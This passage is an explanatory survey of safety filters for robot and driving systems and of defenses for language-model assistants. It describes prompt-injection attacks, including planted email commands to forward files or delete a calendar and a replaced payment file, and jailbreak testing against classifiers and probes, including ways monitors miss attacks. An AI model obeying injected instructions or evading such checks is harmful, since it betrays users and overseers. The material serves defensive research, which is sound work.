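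The simplest choice of α, which *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) uses, is to multiply h by a constant called the gain. Suppose a robot must stay at least 0.10 m from a person's hand. If d is the distance between them, then h = d − 0.10. Suppose also that the hand is still, 0.30 m away, and that the gain is 2 per second. A robot that approaches at speed v lowers h at the rate v, so the condition becomes

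v ≤ 2 × (0.30 − 0.10) = 0.4 m/s.

The filter reduces a 0.6 m/s command from the learned controller to 0.4 m/s but leaves a 0.3 m/s command unchanged. The cap falls to 0.1 m/s when the hand is 0.15 m away and to zero at 0.10 m.

If the hand moves toward the robot at 0.5 m/s, the gap must still close no faster than 0.4 m/s, so the robot has to back away at 0.1 m/s or more. The filter therefore needs an estimate of the hand's speed as well as its position, and the guarantee fails if the arm has no room to retreat.

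The guarantee also depends on the sensors' accuracy. Suppose the hand is 0.20 m away but the sensor reads 0.30 m. The filter then allows 0.4 m/s, twice the correct cap of 2 × (0.20 − 0.10) = 0.2 m/s. If the sensor keeps overestimating the distance by 0.1 m, the robot will keep closing in until the reading approaches 0.10 m, when it is almost touching the hand.

*Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) corrects for this by tightening the condition in proportion to the largest possible error. In the example, this subtracts the gain times the error, 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 m/s, and lowers the cap from 0.4 to 0.2 m/s. That is half the speed the robot could safely use if the reading were accurate. The robot also stops when the reading reaches 0.20 m instead of 0.10 m.

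This correction needs an upper limit on the error. Engineers can establish that limit more easily for a laser rangefinder than for a neural network that finds hands in camera images. If the network misses a hand altogether, there is no distance to correct.

Even with perfect sensing, the filter guarantees only that the robot stays safe, not that it finishes its job. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) explains that a controller that reliably reaches its goal may no longer do so once a filter modifies it. For example, an arm reaching for a cup directly behind a box could get stuck in front of the box because the learned controller keeps commanding a straight path and the filter keeps blocking it.

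### A barrier filter on a robot arm

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a barrier filter named AEGIS to π0.5, Physical Intelligence's vision-language-action model. The filter can't treat every object as an obstacle, because the arm has to touch the things it picks up. A separate vision-language model therefore receives the instruction and a camera image and names the one object most likely to get in the way, such as a red milk carton. A detector finds that object in the image, and depth cameras give its position as a cloud of points. The software encloses the points in one ellipsoid and the robot's gripper in another, and uses the distance between the two as h.

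The team tested the filter in 1,600 simulated episodes, with everyday objects placed near the target or in the arm's path. The filter raised the share of episodes in which π0.5 avoided collisions from 17.1% to 68.9%, and the share of completed tasks from 57.8% to 67.5%. More tasks were completed partly because the unfiltered arm had often knocked over an obstacle and hidden the object it was supposed to pick up. Computing the correction took only 0.356 milliseconds per step.

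Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper can't hit the obstacle if the software has identified the right obstacle and the ellipsoid encloses all of it. Even so, 31% of the episodes included a collision. The calculation worked as proved, and most of these collisions came from perception errors. The vision-language model sometimes named the wrong object, the detector sometimes misplaced it, and the step that removes stray points sometimes made the ellipsoid too small. The filter also protects only the gripper, so the rest of the arm can still hit things.

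The filter's corrections can also cause problems for the network. When the filter lifts the arm over an obstacle, the arm may reach heights that rarely appear in the training data, where π0.5 can behave erratically. This may be why the share of completed tasks fell from 54.3% to 46.3% in the group with the longest tasks, although it rose in the other three groups.

A newer method, described in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026), corrects a whole stretch of motion while the model is still generating it. On one group of these tasks, it avoided collisions in 84% of the episodes and completed 86% of the tasks, compared with 75% and 80% for AEGIS. The lead in completed tasks may only reflect the extra time the robot had. It averaged 484 steps in one scenario, while Hu and colleagues stopped every episode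 in that group at 300.

### Trying out the motion first

Bolla (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, tested a filter that runs each motion in a physics simulator before the robot performs it. This lets the filter predict what will happen when the robot pushes a plate or tilts a full cup, which a barrier around an obstacle doesn't do.

The model proposes half a second of motion at a time, and the robot performs the first half before the model proposes more. The filter copies the state of the world into the simulator and runs the proposed motion there. A motion breaks the rules if it shifts a bystander object by more than 5 mm, presses on something with more than 200 newtons, tilts a carried object too far or makes the arm hit itself. If the motion breaks no rule, the robot performs it. Otherwise the filter tests 15 alternatives from the same model, whose output varies randomly, and picks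 the one with the fewest violations. If all 16 motions break a rule, it also tests two fixed fallback motions. One lifts the gripper by about 2 cm, and the other also moves it about 1 cm away from the nearest bystander object.

The robot was simulated, so the filter's copy of the world was exact. Bolla tested three models on two families of tabletop tasks, LIBERO and LIBERO-Plus, and the share of safe episodes rose by 11.5 to 25.7 percentage points. On LIBERO-10, which has long tasks, the share for π0.5 rose from 70.5% to 94.0%.

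The filter lowered π0.5's success rate on those long tasks from 88.0% to 83.0%. But many of the successes without the filter had broken a safety rule, and the share of episodes that were both safe and successful rose from 62.0% to 81.5% with it. In the other tests, the success rate changed by no more than about three percentage points.

A real robot has no exact copy of its surroundings, so Bolla tested whether learned models could replace the simulator. The standard measure, AUROC, is the probability that a model rates a random dangerous case as more dangerous than a random safe one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Networks trained as safety critics scored 0.778 to 0.864 across many situations, but only 0.551 to 0.560 when ranking the 16 motions available in one situation.

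A critic can score well on the first test by recognizing dangerous situations. If a glass is right beside the gripper, nearly every motion is risky, so the critic can rate them all as dangerous. One critic scored 0.864, as high as any of the others, without any information about the proposed motion. A filter needs to pick out the motion that misses the glass, and the critics could hardly do this. A learned physics model and two models that predict future images or image features did no better.

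Learned critics may still be able to tell safe motions from unsafe ones. These critics had few chances to learn the difference, because only 1,641 of the 46,202 situations in the training data offered both. But developers who report only the first kind of score don't show that a critic is useful for choosing actions.

Bolla also gave the exact simulator slightly wrong object positions. On LIBERO-Spatial, a group of shorter tasks, a median error of 3.18 mm removed 70% of the safety gain. Wrong predictions about the motion accounted for 39 of those 70 percentage points. Much of the rest came from the rule against shifting objects by more than 5 mm. An error could make an object appear to have moved too far already, and the filter then raised no alarm when the robot actually pushed it. On the long tasks, the same error removed 34% of the gain.

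The median error can also make a sensor look more accurate than it is. A network that estimated positions from camera images had a median error of 0.56 mm for bystander objects, but one reading in ten was off by at least 3.4 mm, and errors were larger for the objects the robot was handling. The filter kept less of its safety gain with this network than with random errors of a similar median. As in the example of the hand, the filter's reliability depends more on large errors than on typical ones.

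The method is also currently too slow for a real robot. Each decision covers 0.25 seconds of movement, but on the computer Bolla used, checking took 0.3 to 0.4 seconds on average when the first motion was safe and 5 to 8 seconds when it wasn't.

A cheaper version may be possible, because the fallback motions did most of the work. Bolla ran the filter on π0.5 with and without each part:

| Options available to the filter | Safety gain, LIBERO-Spatial | Safety gain, LIBERO-10 |
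|---|---|---|
| The model's alternatives and the fallback motions | 11.5 points | 23.5 points |
| The model's alternatives only | 5.7 points | 14.0 points |
| The fallback motions only | 10.7 points | 20.0 points |

The alternative motions achieved less because they were often unsafe as well. In 43% of the LIBERO-Spatial decisions where the first motion was unsafe, all 64 motions that Bolla drew from the model were unsafe too. Lifting the gripper avoids this problem because the motion doesn't come from the model. The result supports Simplex's idea of keeping a simple backup, though the filter still needed an accurate prediction to decide when to use it. Using the fallback motions alone also lowered success on the long tasks slightly more, by 7 points instead of 5.

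### A failure detector that reads the network

Another approach is to monitor the network instead of the robot's surroundings. *SAFE* (2025) describes a small detector that uses the internal activity of a vision-language-action model to score how likely the robot is to fail at its task. Its designers noticed that this activity looked similar whenever a robot was failing, even in different tasks. When the score crosses a threshold, the robot can stop, go back a step or ask for help.

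The detector's average AUROC was 0.78 on simulated tasks it hadn't trained on, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative. The detector adds less than a millisecond per step. The designers used successful runs to set the threshold so that only a chosen share of successful runs, say 10%, should trigger a false alarm. This method doesn't limit how many failures the detector misses, and its limit on false alarms depends on new runs resembling the earlier ones, which they may not on an unfamiliar task.

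The detector is also trained to predict task failure, not harm. In Bolla's tests, π0.5 completed 26% of the long tasks while breaking a safety rule, and such a detector would be unlikely to flag those episodes.

A detector that monitors the network's internal activity is not an independent check, because it depends on the same camera as the network. If glare hides a person's hand from the camera, the network's activity may look the same as when no hand is there, so the detector would miss the danger too. This common-cause failure is less likely with a filter that uses its own distance sensor. The detector is better suited to catching a dropped pot or a failed grasp, where the network's activity changes.

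### The toy on the hot stove

Suppose someone tells a robot to put a soft toy on the stove, and the stove is on. The arm can do this without hitting anything, pressing too hard or tilting the toy. A barrier filter would permit every movement, and so would Bolla's simulator, whose rules don't cover heat. Treating the stove as an obstacle would prevent the fire but also stop the robot from cooking. The filter needs to account for the fact that the stove is hot and that the toy, unlike a saucepan, can burn.

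Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, use the toy to illustrate one of three kinds of safety:

- Action safety means staying within physical limits, such as those on collisions, joint angles and force.
- Decision safety means doing things that are appropriate in context, such as keeping toys off hot stoves.
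- Human-centered safety means behaving in ways that people find predictable, understandable and trustworthy.

From this they argue that robots built on large pre-trained models need separate safety components. Their argument has five steps:

1. A robot in an ordinary home needs all three kinds of safety.
2. Nobody can list every hazard in advance. Rules and expectations change, and training data rarely includes disasters.
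3. A model trained to be safe can still fail in an unfamiliar situation, and nothing outside it will then block the dangerous action.
4. Any single outside check covers only part of the problem. A collision filter can't recognize that handing someone a knife is dangerous in a particular context, and a language model that judges plans isn't fast enough to prevent a collision.
5. A robot therefore needs several specialized checks, separate from the main model, that every plan and command must pass through.

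One proposed design has a decision gate that can reject a plan, an action gate that can alter a movement, and monitors that supply information to both. The gates are meant to work together. If a child walks into the path of a robot carrying a hot pan, a decision gate with a fixed rule against hot objects near children would freeze the robot while it is still holding the pan. Here, the monitor instead enlarges the zone around the child that the robot must avoid, for example from 0.3 m to 1.0 m, and the action gate enforces it while the robot puts the pan down farther away. In a barrier function, this changes only the minimum distance. The same method could keep a toy out of the space above a lit burner, but only after another component has recognized the hazard.

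### Training the model to be safe

Kim and colleagues also describe the opposing view, that developers should build safety into the model itself. They cite Google's Gemini Robotics as an example of a model trained to follow written principles. It is also their source for the rule about the toy.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, give the most detailed results for this approach. They trained a household robot by trial and error in simulation to maximize its expected reward, on the condition that

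expected cost of violations of type i ≤ b_i

for each type of violation. The training puts a price on violations and raises it while the robot exceeds the limit, so the robot has to find ways of doing the task that break fewer rules. The simulated homes deliberately included hazards such as narrow corners, fragile objects placed close together, knives on table edges and active stovetops.

The comparison below is with FLaRe, a method that trains the same starting model for task success alone. Each violation usually adds one point to the cost figures.

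| Task | Success, FLaRe | Success, SafeVLA | Violation cost, FLaRe | Violation cost, SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% | 86.5% | 12.4 | 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2% | 92.8% | 7.1 | 0.4 |
| Find and fetch an object | 60.5% | 63.7% | 43.4 | 8.1 |

The total cost fell by 84% without any loss of success. The robot also behaved more safely on tasks designed to be impossible, where its average cost was 2.2, compared with 71.7 for FLaRe. Unfamiliar colors raised the cost of fetching an object to 15.3, still well below FLaRe's cost in familiar surroundings.

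Training can teach a robot to avoid hazards that a geometric filter would miss, such as a hot stove. But Zhang and colleagues first had to write those hazards into the simulator. When they trained the robot in simple rooms without them, its safety cost for finding an object was 5.0 instead of 1.9. Their stove rule is also too crude to distinguish a toy from a saucepan, as the earlier example requires, because it forbids all contact with dangerous equipment.

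The training condition also limits only the average violation score, and the team set that limit at 20% of FLaRe's. The trained robot still made about eight violations per fetching task, and nothing in the method prevents a rare serious one. *ShieldVLA* (2026) presents a training method that estimates when the robot is close to an unavoidable violation and switches from rewarding the task to rewarding recovery. Across five sets of tasks, this cut the violation score by an average of 57% and raised the success rate by 13 percentage points compared with SafeVLA, but these averages don't rule out rare serious violations either.

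### Are separate guardrails necessary?

Kim and colleagues make a good case that a robot needs more than one kind of protection, but they don't show that separate guardrails are necessary. They give examples instead of experiments, and they don't specify how much risk is acceptable. Without such a standard, showing that a safety-trained model can fail doesn't rule out a model that fails rarely enough to use on its own.

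Separate checks can fail too. Kim and colleagues want checks that a robot can't bypass, but a check can screen every command and still fail to detect a dangerous one. All of π0.5's commands went through AEGIS, and the arm still collided with something in nearly a third of the episodes. A decision gate for the toy and the stove would probably have to be another large learned model. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such a model may share training data with the one it checks, and so make some of the same mistakes.

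If a company wants a limit on a robot arm's speed or force to hold whatever the network outputs, it needs a component after the network to enforce that limit. This can be as simple as a motor controller that caps the arm's force. The component doesn't need to recognize hands or stoves, so perception errors don't affect it, but it also can't detect most of the hazards that concern Kim and colleagues.

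Testing the broader claim would require running the same robot with safety training, with outside checks, and with both. The AEGIS experiments didn't include a safety-trained model, and the SafeVLA experiments didn't include an outside filter, so neither set shows whether safety training or outside checks prevent more harm.

The combination may work best, partly because a robot that proposes fewer dangerous movements needs fewer corrections. Hu and colleagues suggest training the network on the unusual positions that corrections lead to. Kim and colleagues also suggest training the main model to avoid proposing actions that the gates reject. This could make the robot less hesitant, but a network trained against a gate might also learn which dangerous movements the gate misses. Developers who do this should keep at least one check out of the training and use it only for testing.

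## Separating instructions from untrusted text in language-model assistants

An assistant that can send email and open files needs checks on its actions, as a robot does. But it also processes some text from strangers, and it may carry out instructions in that text.

### One stream for commands and documents

Prompt injection occurs when an assistant follows text that it should use only as information, as if the text were a command from the user. For example, if a user asks for a summary of the day's email and one message contains an instruction to forward private files, the assistant may forward the files instead of summarizing the message.

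Ordinary software avoids the equivalent problem by keeping commands and data in separate channels. For example, a database can receive a query with a blank in it and, separately, the name that fills the blank, so it never runs the name as a command. A language model has only one channel. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, explain that the software around a model keeps the conversation as a list of messages, each marked as coming from the developer, the user, the model or a tool, but joins them into a single string before feeding them to the model.

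The marks become more tokens in the string. The network processes every token with the same weights, and any token can influence the output. Training can make a model less likely to follow instructions that come after a "tool" mark, but, as with the price rule in a booking bot's prompt, nothing guarantees that the model will ignore them. Willison (2025), the programmer who named prompt injection, wrote in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that there was no known reliable way to make a model follow instructions in one category of text but not in another.

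An assistant can't ignore every instruction in a document, because users sometimes want it to follow them. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user asking an assistant to complete the tasks due today in a to-do app. The same sentence can be a real task or an attack, depending on who wrote it.

### How CaMeL handles one request

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presented CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that separates instructions from untrusted text. It divides the work between two language models and an ordinary program, as Willison had proposed in 2023. Suppose a user types "Email the meeting notes to Bob", and Bob's address appears only in the notes.

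1. A planning model receives the request and a description of the available tools, but no outside text. It writes a short program that finds the notes, extracts Bob's address from them and sends them to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the notes and stores them without showing them to the planning model.
3. The interpreter gives the notes to a second, quarantined model, which has no tools, and asks for Bob's address. The answer has to be in the form of an email address.
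4. The interpreter labels every value with its origin and with who may read it. Because the address came from the notes, it carries a label that marks it as untrusted.
5. Before the email goes out, a policy written in code checks these labels and allows or denies the action. For example, it might allow the email if the recipient already has access to the notes, and otherwise ask the user to approve it.

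If a stranger has added a command to the notes telling the assistant to delete the user's calendar, the quarantined model might try to follow it. But that model has no tool for deleting anything, and the plan contains no deletion step.

If the stranger's text instead makes the quarantined model return the wrong address, separating the two models doesn't help, because the plan still sends the notes to whatever address the model returns. Willison's original design had this gap. CaMeL closes it with the labels and the policy, which would stop the email because the stranger has no right to read the notes.

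### Tasks completed and attacks stopped

Researchers usually test such defenses on AgentDojo, a set of 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, banking, Slack and travel settings. The attacks are instructions planted in the information that the assistant's tools return. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) compared several defenses for an assistant based on GPT-4o. For CaMeL, they used the published results because they couldn't fully reproduce them.

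| Defense | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Injection detector | 41.5% | 21.1% | 8.0% |
| Sanitizer (a model that removes suspicious text from tool results) | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0% |
| CaMeL | 53.6% | 54.5% | 0% |

CaMeL stopped every attack, but an assistant using it completed far fewer tasks than an undefended assistant when neither was under attack. It also used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens.

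The sanitizer also let no attacks through, with a smaller loss in task completion, but its result is weaker evidence of security. It is a language model that judges which text looks suspicious, so a cleverer attack might get past it. Bhagwatkar and colleagues argue that AgentDojo's attacks are too weak, and they built stronger ones. CaMeL's design blocks every attack that its guarantee covers. AgentDojo is therefore more useful for measuring how much a defense reduces task completion than for ranking defenses that all let no attacks through.

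CaMeL completes fewer tasks partly because of its policies. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran it on the 16 banking tasks, three times each. With the policies off, it completed 32 of 48 runs with GPT-5.2 and 34 with a second model, MiMo-v2.5, but a few attacks succeeded. With the policies on, it completed only 18 runs with each model, and no attack succeeded in any completed run. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports another rerun, on all 97 tasks, in which none of the 629 attacks succeeded but CaMeL completed only 29 tasks. *SPA* (2026) found a similar tradeoff in a different system that also plans first. Enforcing the labels stopped the few attacks that still succeeded but cut the share of completed tasks from 53% to 29%.

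The rest of the performance loss comes from planning before reading anything. An ordinary assistant can change its approach when a file turns out to be empty, but CaMeL can only follow branches that the planning model wrote in advance. Stronger models seem to handle this better. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL without policies on industrial maintenance tasks that a coordinating agent divides among four others. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

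Better models may help less with the tasks lost to the policies, because a policy blocks a forbidden task whichever model writes the plan. Garby and colleagues reduce this loss by letting the planning model approve specific uses of untrusted data before it is exposed to that data. Their system completed 36 of the 48 banking runs with GPT-5.2. Across three models, attacks succeeded in two of the 1,296 runs that were attacked.

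Planning ahead is much harder when the assistant operates a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) found that such plans needed about 41 tool calls and 40 branches on average, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo. About half of each plan consisted of fallback steps that never ran. The paper's version of CaMeL kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models without it.

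### What the guarantee leaves open

CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text can't add an action to the plan, and that no action goes ahead if the labels violate its policy. These guarantees don't cover whether a document's content is true. If someone has changed the date of the next meeting in the notes, CaMeL will send Bob the wrong date. A quarantined model that summarizes the notes can also make mistakes, with or without an attacker.

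The problem is worse when the user asks the assistant to act on what a document says. In both successful attacks on Garby and colleagues' system, the user asked the assistant to read a text file and make the payment it described. The attacker had replaced the file's contents, so the assistant carried out the attack by doing what the user asked. A policy could block every payment based on a file, but it would also block payments for genuine bills.

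Untrusted text can also affect which planned branch the program takes. Foerster and colleagues found that a misleading web page could cause the model that examines the screen to produce a false report and send the program down the wrong branch. They tested using a second model to check each report, but that model can also be wrong, so the check reduces the risk without removing it.

The guarantee also depends on the surrounding software. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter can fail to label a value that depends only indirectly on secret or untrusted data. Their own interpreter has machine-checked proofs that rule out such errors. But someone still has to write policies that match what the user wants, and a policy that often asks for approval may lead tired users to approve everything.

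The guarantee also does not automatically extend to a team of assistants, even when it holds for each one. Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents, each protected by CaMeL, and 0.5% of attacks succeeded with GPT-4.1 and 0.4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. In every successful attack, one agent had included untrusted text in its request to another, and the second agent's planning model treated the whole request as trusted. When the researchers made the agents pass instructions and data separately, with the labels attached, none of the 949 attacks succeeded with any of the five models.

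### Checking the plan before it runs

CaMeL checks each action just before carrying it out, so it may do most of a long job before a policy stops it. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, add a check of the whole plan before any tool runs. CaMeLoT converts the plan into a diagram of every path the program could take, and a standard verification program tests rules such as

AG(send_message ⇒ recipient_trusted),

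where AG means "at every step of every possible path". In the example, Bob's address would come from the quarantined model, so the plan breaks this rule. CaMeLoT would reject it before opening the notes, and give the planning model the path that broke the rule so that it can write a better plan.

CaMeLoT can also enforce rules about the order of actions, which CaMeL's separate checks can't easily express. For example, it can require that a company's security assistant disconnect a computer only after someone approves it, or that every incident ticket eventually be resolved or passed on. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven plans that each broke one such rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven and a simplified CaMeL caught one, but the researchers had chosen most of the rules to be ones CaMeL couldn't enforce.

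Some facts aren't available before the program runs, such as who will have access to a file when the program sends it. CaMeLoT fully reproduced 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies on trusted data and left the rest to CaMeL's checks during the run. It treats a value as untrusted whenever its origin is uncertain, so it can reject safe plans, such as the one for Bob if he already has access to the notes.

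CaMeLoT can also use a language model to derive rules from the user's request, such as a rule that the plan for Bob must include sending an email. The model identified exactly the right actions for 85 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks. If it proposes a wrong rule, CaMeLoT could enforce that rule exactly as written.

### Classifiers that screen the conversation

CaMeL treats the user's instructions as trusted, so it offers no protection when the user is the attacker. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get a model to produce something its developers have forbidden, such as instructions for making a chemical weapon. Companies often screen for this with classifiers, separate models that flag harmful requests or replies.

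Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes one such system. Anthropic wrote a list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content, used its Claude model to generate many examples of each, and trained one classifier on requests and another on replies. In a test with 10,000 generated jailbreak attempts, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They refused an extra 0.38% of harmless requests, a difference small enough to be due to chance, and used 23.7% more computing power. In a public challenge with 339 participants, one person found a universal jailbreak, a single method that worked for all eight forbidden questions.

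The first system had a weakness familiar from modular pipelines. Its reply classifier didn't receive the request, and some replies looked harmless without it. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the successor, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore used an "exchange classifier" that judges the reply together with the request. To reduce computation, they added a lighter first stage that passes only suspicious exchanges to the main classifier. Finally, they replaced the first stage with a probe, a very small classifier that uses the main model's internal activations.

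Paid testers attacked each version. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Version | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Computing cost (exchange classifier = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | about 67 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 100 |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | about 19 |
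| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 1 | 198,000 | under 2.5 |

The cost clearly fell, but the counts are too small to show that the later versions are safer, since chance could explain the differences. Experts outside the program also used automated tools to find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version that the paid attackers had missed.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final version flagged only 0.05% of real traffic, added about 1% to the computation, and that no one had yet found a universal jailbreak for it. These results are for weapons-related content, so they don't show how well similar classifiers would detect commands hidden in a document. In Bhagwatkar and colleagues' comparison on AgentDojo, a simple injection detector halved the number of ordinary tasks completed and still missed some attacks.

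### Reusing the main model's activations

The probe is cheap because the main model has already done most of the work. For each token, it takes the model's activations ψ and computes

p = σ(Wᵀψ + b),

where W and b are learned numbers and σ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. During training, Cunningham and colleagues averaged the scores over several neighboring tokens before applying σ, so that one odd word wouldn't make a whole reply look harmful.

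On a fixed set of existing jailbreaks, the probe did about as well as a small separate classifier, and combining the two worked better than using either alone, so they evidently make somewhat different mistakes. Anthropic also argues that an attacker can manipulate a model's output more easily than its activations. This is plausible, but the paid attackers tested the probe only in combination with the separate classifier, so their results don't show how well the probe alone would resist attacks.

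The drawback of this approach is that the probe depends on the main model. If the main model doesn't represent a disguised request as harmful, the probe may have nothing to detect, just as a failure detector that uses a robot's network can miss a hand that the camera missed. A separate classifier processes the text independently, so it might still catch the request.

According to United Nations University's *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent*, the probe in the final system flags about 5.5% of exchanges, and the separate classifier examines only those. The final decision gives 55% of the weight to the probe and 45% to the classifier. The classifier can therefore correct the probe's false alarms, but it can't catch attacks that the probe misses. Sending a random sample of the other 94.5% to the classifier would let the company estimate how many attacks the probe misses.

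A probe also fits only the model it was trained on. Retraining the main model can change what its activations represent, so the company has to test the probe again and probably retrain it. A classifier that uses only text can work with a new model. An outside auditor can also run it on saved conversations, but would need access to the main model's activations to rerun a probe.

### Training the model to resist

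Developers can also train the main model to ignore injected commands. Nikolaou and colleagues describe several methods, including StruQ and SecAlign. StruQ puts markers around trusted and untrusted text and trains the model to ignore instructions in the untrusted part. SecAlign trains the model to prefer replies that answer the user over replies that follow the injected command. Neither method requires the assistant to plan in advance, so it can still adapt as it works.

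Recent models resist the standard attacks well. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests without CaMeL, 36.1% of the 949 attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. These tests don't isolate the effect of training, since the models differ in many other ways. Only 2.1% of the attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, but it completed only 28% of the ordinary tasks, so it may have been too weak to carry out many of the attackers' instructions.

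GPT-5.5's result is also compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 0.4%, and AgentDojo's attacks aren't designed to exploit a particular model's weaknesses. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating the result as evidence of general immunity, and cite a large public competition in which attacks succeeded against every leading model tested.

Even a very low rate matters when attackers can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 5,000 emails succeeds is

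1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99%.

Willison similarly argues that a classifier that catches 99% of attacks isn't enough, because an attacker's job is to find the other 1%. CaMeL's guarantee doesn't weaken with more attempts, as long as it covers that kind of attack and its interpreter and policies are correct.

Trained resistance and fixed limits can work together, as with robot guardrails. If an assistant only summarizes web pages and has no access to private data, an injected command can do little harm, so trained resistance may be enough. Fixed limits are easier to justify for an assistant that can send money, even if it completes fewer tasks. Training is also useful inside CaMeL, whose guarantee doesn't prevent the quarantined model from returning a false address or summary. A quarantined model that resists injected commands is less likely to return one.

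## Driving systems: controlled comparisons and the road record

Driving companies also combine trained behavior with fixed limits, and some of their cars have now driven enough miles to have meaningful crash rates. Those rates can show whether one company's cars crash less often than human drivers, but they are much weaker evidence about whether the way the company divides up its software is the reason.

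### What the companies run

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is the best-known end-to-end system on the road. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe version 12, released in 2024, as a single network that replaced everything between the cameras and the vehicle's controls, including thousands of lines of hand-written rules. They add that the latest version may combine several models. In the version sold to car owners, the driver remains responsible and must watch the road. Tesla's robotaxis use a modified version of the same software.

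Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a shift from a pipeline of many small modules, which it calls "modular spaghetti", to fewer, larger models. But Waymo rejects a single network from pixels to steering, and has added a separate validation layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. The layer is partly learned, so it can make learned mistakes too. Waymo calls it a "hard backstop", but its description omits how often the layer intervenes and what it misses.

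GM and Mobileye both use the name "compound AI", but for quite different designs. *Compound AI* (Agarwal, 2026) describes GM's version. A shared network produces readable tracks and maps, and the trajectory generator receives these along with hidden vectors. Guardrails then check the trajectory against physical limits, drivable space and safety margins. Judged by the four questions, GM's design is close to UniAD with a stronger final check. But the guardrails aren't a fully independent check, because they can use the same tracks and maps as the trajectory generator.

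Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) describes something closer to a pipeline, in which engineers develop perception, planning and actuation separately and add redundant sensors and explicit safety rules. Agarwal argues that designs like this are easier to certify but handle new areas and rare events less well. Both companies are describing their own products, and neither account includes a test against the alternatives.

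NVIDIA runs two stacks side by side. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in January 2026 that an arbiter gives control to the end-to-end Alpamayo model when it classifies the situation as safe for that model, and otherwise to a simpler conventional stack. This resembles the Simplex design for robots, which also requires the arbiter to detect trouble in time. Wayve, a London company that licenses its software to carmakers, trains an end-to-end model that doesn't depend on high-definition maps.

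The companies' descriptions answer the four questions roughly as follows:

| System | Trained together? | Readable intermediate output? | What the planner receives | Outside veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla FSD | Yes | None that driving depends on | Hidden vectors | A human supervisor, in the version for owners |
| Waymo | Within a few large models | Not described in detail | Not described in detail | Validation layer |
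| GM | Yes, after some separate training | Tracks and maps | Tracks, maps and hidden vectors | Guardrails on the trajectory |
| Mobileye | Mostly separately | Yes | Mainly readable outputs | Explicit safety rules |
| NVIDIA | One stack is, the other isn't | Yes, including Alpamayo's written reasons | Differs by stack | Arbiter between the stacks |

### A safe following distance

Mobileye's explicit rules are called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua published them in 2017 in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. The simplest rule sets the distance a car must keep from the vehicle ahead:

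d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r is the speed of the rear car and v_f that of the car in front. The rule assumes the worst in a fixed order. The front car brakes as hard as it can, at a rate B. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond, and may be accelerating at a rate a in the meantime. It then brakes at a rate of at least b, which is gentler than B. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it responds, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the braking distance of the car in front.

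Suppose both cars are traveling at 20 meters per second (about 45 mph), ρ is half a second, a is 2 m/s², b is 4 m/s² and B is 8 m/s². The required distance is

10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40.4 meters.

If the gap falls below this, the rear car has to start braking within half a second and keep braking until the gap is safe again. As long as the assumptions hold, it can't run into the car in front.

The required gap depends heavily on the numbers the designers choose. On a wet road where the rear car can only be relied on to brake at 3 m/s², it needs a gap of 58.8 meters. On a dry road, 32 meters is enough if the designers assume that the front car never brakes harder than 6 m/s². They may be tempted to make this assumption because other drivers tend to cut into a 40-meter gap in city traffic, and the car then has to brake again.

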